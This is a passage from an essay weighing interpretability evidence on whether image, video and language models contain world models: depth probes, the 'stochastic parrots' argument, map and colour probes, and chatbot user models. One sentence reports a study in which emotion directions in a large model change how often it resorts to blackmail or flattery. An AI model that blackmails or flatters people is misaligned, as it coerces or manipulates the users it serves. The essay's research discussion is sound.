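Both of Chen and colleagues' interventions on Stable Diffusion moved something across the picture, so they would also work on a network that refines a rough layout, which is roughly what denoising does. According to the slides, Stable Diffusion contains "an internal geometric representation that helps shape the image it creates". The evidence supports this, but not the stronger idea that the network builds a three-dimensional scene and then renders it.

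Brodjian and colleagues also encouraged a more scene-like representation by showing each strip from a new viewpoint that the network couldn't anticipate. Edits to the discs' positions then worked much better. In a version with eight pixels, the scores of the two editing methods rose from +0.21 and −0.07 to +0.55 and +0.42. Single pictures don't encourage such a representation in this way, but videos with a moving camera may.

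### Good features and faulty pictures

Video generators seem to contain more than a depth map. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes to place the visible points of four video frames in one shared 3D space. On large, cluttered scenes, the error was 1.05 with activations from WAN2.1-14B, an open video generator, and 1.38 with Fast3R, a network trained specifically to reconstruct 3D scenes. Fast3R was slightly better on videos of single objects, a dataset it had trained on. The probes were small transformers that could compute a fair amount themselves, and their labels came from another network. But the same kind of probe had an error of 2.81 with features from an image network that processed each frame separately, so the probe alone can't explain WAN2.1-14B's low error.

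Image generators have also become good at estimating depth in photographs. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, briefly trained Google's Nano Banana Pro to draw depth maps and similar diagrams. It scored 0.929 for depth across four datasets, against 0.918 for the specialist network Depth Anything 3. This extra training included synthetic 3D data, so it may have taught the model some geometry as well as the format. *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026) avoids this problem by testing image editors without such training. The best of three estimated which way surfaces face with an average error of 17.7 degrees, about the same as Gabeur and colleagues' model. Another was off by 68 degrees, though an editor can also score badly by using the wrong colours for its answer. Both studies test what generators can draw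 on request, which is not evidence that they use the same geometry when they invent a scene.

Image generators often make geometric mistakes in the scenes they invent. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, trained classifiers to recognise generated pictures from geometric features alone: objects and their shadows, straight lines, or perspective. On outdoor pictures where an ordinary pixel-based classifier did no better than chance, the perspective classifier rated a generated picture as more likely to be generated than a real one about 84 percent of the time. Unusual camera angles could account for some of this, but the researchers also show shadows that point in different directions and parallel lines that don't converge properly. They cite Chen and colleagues' study and argue that generators can't fully turn such internal "understanding" into accurate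 geometry. *ControlVP* (2025) reports the same problem with parallel lines in DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Those image generators are old by now, but newer video generators have the same problem. Dou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring 3D Spatial Geometric Consistency in Dynamic Video Generation*, report that realistic generated videos often have inconsistent geometry. *GeCo* (2025) found fewer inconsistencies in Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 than in open models that produce a similar amount of motion. WAN 2.2, the successor to the generator that did so well in Huang and colleagues' tests, did badly in complex scenes.

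The two sets of findings are compatible. Sarkar and colleagues point out that correct perspective requires distant parts of a picture to agree closely. Chen and colleagues' best depth readings came from a grid of 16 by 16 positions, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of the final picture. A map that coarse can put a car in front of a house without making the lines of the roof meet where they should. The faults are therefore consistent with a rough 3D model that influences the picture, though they count against an accurate one that governs all of it.

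### From pictures to language

The Stable Diffusion result supports the weak form of Viégas and Wattenberg's hypothesis for a second kind of network. The denoiser was never trained to predict depth, so the result also shows that a network trained only on surface data can learn more than surface statistics.

The depth map inside Stable Diffusion can't show that language models represent the world their text describes. A photograph is a projection of a scene, so distance affects the size, sharpness and overlap of what appears in it. Text has no such physical link to its subject, since a writer can leave out where things are, get it wrong or make it up. The denoiser also differs from a language model in design and training task, and Chen and colleagues did not probe the separate network that processes Stable Diffusion's prompts.

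## Whether the evidence answers the "stochastic parrots" view

At Radcliffe, Viégas named one work from the camp she disagrees with, the "stochastic parrots" paper. Most of Bender, Gebru and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) is about the problems with ever larger language models, such as their energy use and the biases in their training text. In one short passage, though, they describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how such forms tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They add that its text has no basis in communicative intent, in "any model of the world" or in "any model of the reader's state of mind". In their view, readers supply the meaning, because people look for an intention behind any fluent text.

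This passage contains two claims. The first, about mechanism, is that the network only combines statistics about words and has no model of the world or the reader. The second, about meaning, is that its text refers to nothing and expresses no intention. The second could be true even if the first is false. For example, a satnav contains a map and uses it to produce the words "turn left", but few people think it intends to tell them anything.

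### The argument from form

The claim about meaning rests on a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, *Climbing towards NLU*. Bender (2024) repeats its definitions in a set of lecture slides. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, meaning is a set of pairs

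M ⊆ E × I

and to understand an expression is to work out the intent that goes with it. Somebody who says "It's cold in here" may want the window shut. A text contains the sentence but not the wish.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps the undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. After listening for long enough, it can imitate one of them in routine conversation. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never been able to connect "bear" or "stick" with anything, so it can't give useful advice.

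The argument assumes that language models are trained only on form. Viégas accepts this for next-word prediction, but chatbots are then trained further on people's judgements of their answers, a stage she and Wattenberg mention in their October 2024 slides. Those judgements carry some information about what people wanted, so the argument doesn't strictly cover the chatbot in which Viégas's lab found a user model, though it does cover Othello-GPT, which was trained only on game moves.

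The next premise is the definition of meaning, which no measurement of activations could refute, though one can reject it on other grounds. Startwords' *Mapping Latent Spaces*, an essay by a scholar of historical texts, objects that historians routinely find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and genres that never had a single author with a clear purpose. Viégas's experiments don't support either side of this dispute over the word "meaning".

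Her evidence bears on the argument's final step, from "the training data contain only form" to "the network has only statistics of form". Othello-GPT's internal board is a counterexample, because a list of moves carries enough information about the game that modeling the board is a good way to predict the next move. Bender and Koller could accept this and still say that the network means nothing by "E3".

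Bender's statements leave room for such structure. In her slides, she grants that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, so a model of word distributions picks up clues about meaning, along with biases "and nothing like understanding". In her essay *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, she stands by the phrase as one attempt to vividly describe how these models produce text. She has since added another, "synthetic text extruding machine". Both phrases describe how the text is produced and what it lacks, so finding a board in a model's activations wouldn't oblige her to withdraw either.

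Another of the paper's authors has explained the metaphor more mildly, saying that training associates each piece of text with "numeric information about the sequences it tends to occur in". A reader quotes the passage under the forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*. Viégas could agree with it, since she asks what that numeric information contains. The post argues that the parrot critique is refuted on some readings and valid on others, which seems right. Her evidence counts against the reading that denies any model of the world, though for language models that evidence has to come from text rather than board games.

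### Colours and places

Viégas told her Radcliffe audience that language models arrange colours like a colour wheel and places like a map of the world, although nobody gave them either. For colour, she and Wattenberg had cited *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021), a study of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models that are small by today's standards. Using 18 common English colour words, the researchers compared how similar the models' activations were for each pair of words with how similar the two colours look to people. Their measure of agreement is 1 when the two sets of similarities rank the pairs in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.

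When the words appeared in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored between 0.23 and 0.26. RoBERTa reached 0.33 on words without context. These scores are modest, and simpler methods came close. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector based on its neighbours in text, scored 0.23, and counts of neighbouring words reached 0.17.

A second test looks much more impressive but tells us little about what the language models learned. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the models' vectors to the positions of 330 colour samples in a space based on human perception, and it explained roughly three quarters of the variation beyond a control with shuffled colours. But the vector for each sample was an average of the vectors for the words that 51 people had used to name it. If half of them said "red" and half "orange", the sample's vector was already halfway between the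 vectors for those two words. Replacing the word vectors with eighteen random ones would preserve those proportions just as well. The similarity scores are better evidence, and they support a rough ordering of colours more than a colour wheel.

The evidence for a map is stronger. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the probes explained 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates of places they had not trained on. Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that this might not require a map, because if the network merely encodes which country a place is in, the probe can learn from its own training data where each country lies. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. The probes usually put the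 omitted country's places in roughly the right direction relative to other countries, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has its own geometry, and they claim only "basic ingredients" of a world model.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of the map can be recovered from word associations alone. The simplest method averaged the fixed vectors of the words in a place's name. A better one used fixed vectors trained on Wikipedia, one per article, so places with the same name had different vectors. Neither uses a network to process the name in context. The last column shows how well each method orders places within the same country, where 1 would be perfect.

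| Source of the prediction | Variation explained (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Order within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Llama 2's median error is less than a third of the next best. However, predicting every place at the average position of its country would explain 96 to 97 percent of the variation, so a high score mostly reflects knowing which country a place is in. A map should also show where places lie within a country, and even Llama 2 does poorly at that. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. Much of the map therefore doesn't seem to be learned in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's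 sense, because simple statistics already contain it.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) helps to explain why. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia place the months in a circle, in the right order. The circle remained after the researchers deleted all data on how often the months occur near each other. Presumably words such as "snow" and "harvest" are enough to put January near February. The paper also explains mathematically why simple probes can read places and dates from such vectors. These patterns in word use exist because the year has seasons and neighbouring countries share languages and trade.

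Newer models show similar structure. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) tested text-embedding-004, a Google model that turns text into vectors, on place names. Its results suggest that the vectors may reflect how longitude wraps around the globe, with a correlation of 0.93 in the best case. But word statistics can also produce a circle, as they do for the months.

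Barenholtz also describes a more important result from a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions in the model for the emotion a character in a story is feeling, and reported that these directions affect how often the model resorts to blackmail or flattery. Barenholtz tested averaged word vectors on stories written to the same recipe, which banned naming the emotion. The vectors picked the right one of 12 emotions 41 to 51 percent of the time, against about 8 percent for guessing. Being able to read the emotion from the model is therefore weak evidence that it represents anything beyond vocabulary. The directions' effect on behaviour is better evidence, and Barenholtz says the comparison with word vectors can't address that effect.

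There is little evidence of that kind for the map. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed one neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values, and this changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. But that neuron tracks time, not place.

### "A world model or a word model?"

Viégas's most direct test concerns the user model. It grew out of ChatGPT's switch to feminine Portuguese after she mentioned a dress. The switch might reflect an internal record of her gender or just the words that usually appear with "dress". In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, looked for such records in the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

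Real conversations rarely come with reliable facts about the user, so the team had OpenAI's models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. This produced 3,000 conversations for socioeconomic status. The researchers ended each one with an unfinished sentence from the chatbot, "I think the socioeconomic status of this user is", and trained a linear probe on the activations at that point. The probe was right 97 percent of the time.

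The unfinished sentence prompts the network to work out the answer, so the 97 percent score shows that the network can infer status when prompted, not that it keeps a running estimate. For interventions, the team trained separate probes without the sentence. The score also measures agreement with another model's portrayal of how rich and poor people talk. Barenholtz did not test these conversations, but a comparison with averaged word vectors would be easy to run, and it would be surprising if the vectors did badly.

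In their slides, Viégas and Wattenberg frame the question as "a world model or a word model". The probe's reading is "wealthy" after the sentence "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The network could be inferring something about the user, or it could simply associate Rolls-Royce with money. To separate the two, they put car brands of increasing price, from Kia to Rolls-Royce, into sentences about the user's car and a stranger's. The reading rose with the price for "I have a … car". For "George told me his friend has a … car", Viégas says the prediction "does not change", according to Coconote's transcript. The reading also rose for "My dad has a … car", though apparently by less than for the user's own car.

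Suppose a pure word model represents a sentence as the average of fixed word vectors, and a linear probe reads that average. The probe's reading is then the average of one score per word. If the scores for "Rolls-Royce" and "Kia" differ by d, swapping one brand for the other in a sentence of n words changes the reading by d/n.

| Sentence | Words | Change predicted by word averages | Change Viégas reported |
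|---|---|---|---|
| I have a … car | 5 | d/5 | Rises |
| My dad has a … car | 6 | d/6 | Rises, apparently less |
| George told me his friend has a … car | 9 | d/9 | None |

The word average gives the right order simply because the sentences differ in length. But it also predicts that the friend's car would have 5/9 the effect of the user's own, and Viégas saw no effect from the friend's car, which fixed associations with the brand can't explain.

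Associations with whole phrases are harder to exclude. The network may have learned that an expensive brand after "I have" tends to come with other signs of wealth. The sentence about the father's car counts against the simplest version of this idea, because it doesn't contain "I have". But a slightly broader rule, under which the brand counts if the owner is "I" or "my" somebody, would fit all three results. Sentences such as "I wash a Rolls-Royce for a living" or "My dad had to sell his Rolls-Royce" would be a better test, because they use wording associated with wealth to describe situations that suggest a lack of it. The slides show the results only as curves, without numbers, and the 2024 paper doesn't include the comparison, so for now it is a promising demonstration.

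### The flight to Hawaii

The car sentences test whether the reading follows the user's situation. To test whether it also affects the chatbot's answers, the researchers pushed the activations along the direction for status while the chatbot replied to a user in Boston who asked how to get to Hawaii. At the middle setting, it mentioned direct and connecting flights. At the low setting, it wrote that there were "no direct flights" and offered only connections. At the high setting, according to Viégas's talk, it suggested private jets and helicopters.

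Viégas herself raised the objection that private jets and wealth go together in text, so pushing the network towards wealth might just make "private jet" more likely. That could well explain the answer at the high setting. It explains the answer at the low setting less easily, because the chatbot not only used cheaper-sounding words but also contradicted a fact it had given at the middle setting. The direction clearly affects the content of the answer, but it is still uncertain whether the direction represents the user's status or something vaguer, such as the kind of text people write for readers with little money.

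One question in the slides is whether the user model *mediates* the output, meaning that what the user writes changes the user model, which in turn changes the answer. The car test covers the first link and the Hawaii test the second, but the two tests use different sentences. A full test would have the user mention a Rolls-Royce before asking about Hawaii, check that the answer changes, then hold the status direction fixed and see whether the change disappears. If the change remained, the Rolls-Royce would be affecting the answer by some other route.

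Chen, Wu and colleagues complicate the matter further by documenting cases in which the probes misclassify people in line with stereotypes. A prejudiced user model is still a user model, but under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, the probe's reading has to match a description of the world. If it matches how wealthy a user sounds to a language model and not how wealthy the user is, the network has a model of the user's manner of writing, which is much closer to what Bender and colleagues would expect.

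Even if a chatbot accurately estimated a user's wealth, that wouldn't quite contradict the 2021 paper, which denies that there is a model of the reader's "state of mind". Status, age and gender aren't states of mind, and Viégas and Wattenberg wrote in 2023 that much of the user model would be more "down-to-earth" than that. The results do count against the broader idea that a chatbot represents nothing about the user.

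### Do the new proofs settle it?

Bender and Koller also made predictions about behaviour. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls that they thought correctly completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond "any pure LM". AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The proofs are new, so the systems can't have copied them, and "haphazardly" no longer credibly describes how these systems combine symbols.

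The proofs don't show which camp is right, though. A program can check a formal proof without any access to what the symbols stand for, so form alone should go furthest in mathematics, and success there neither supports nor weakens the claim about meaning. It does make the claim about mechanism less plausible, because it is hard to see how a system could find long proofs without keeping track of what it has established. But a correct proof doesn't reveal what the network represented while producing it. Barenholtz treats behaviour as evidence alongside interventions, and asks for tests in which the facts conflict with the usual associations of the words. To find out whether a network has a model of a mathematical object, researchers would still have to look for one in its activations and change it.
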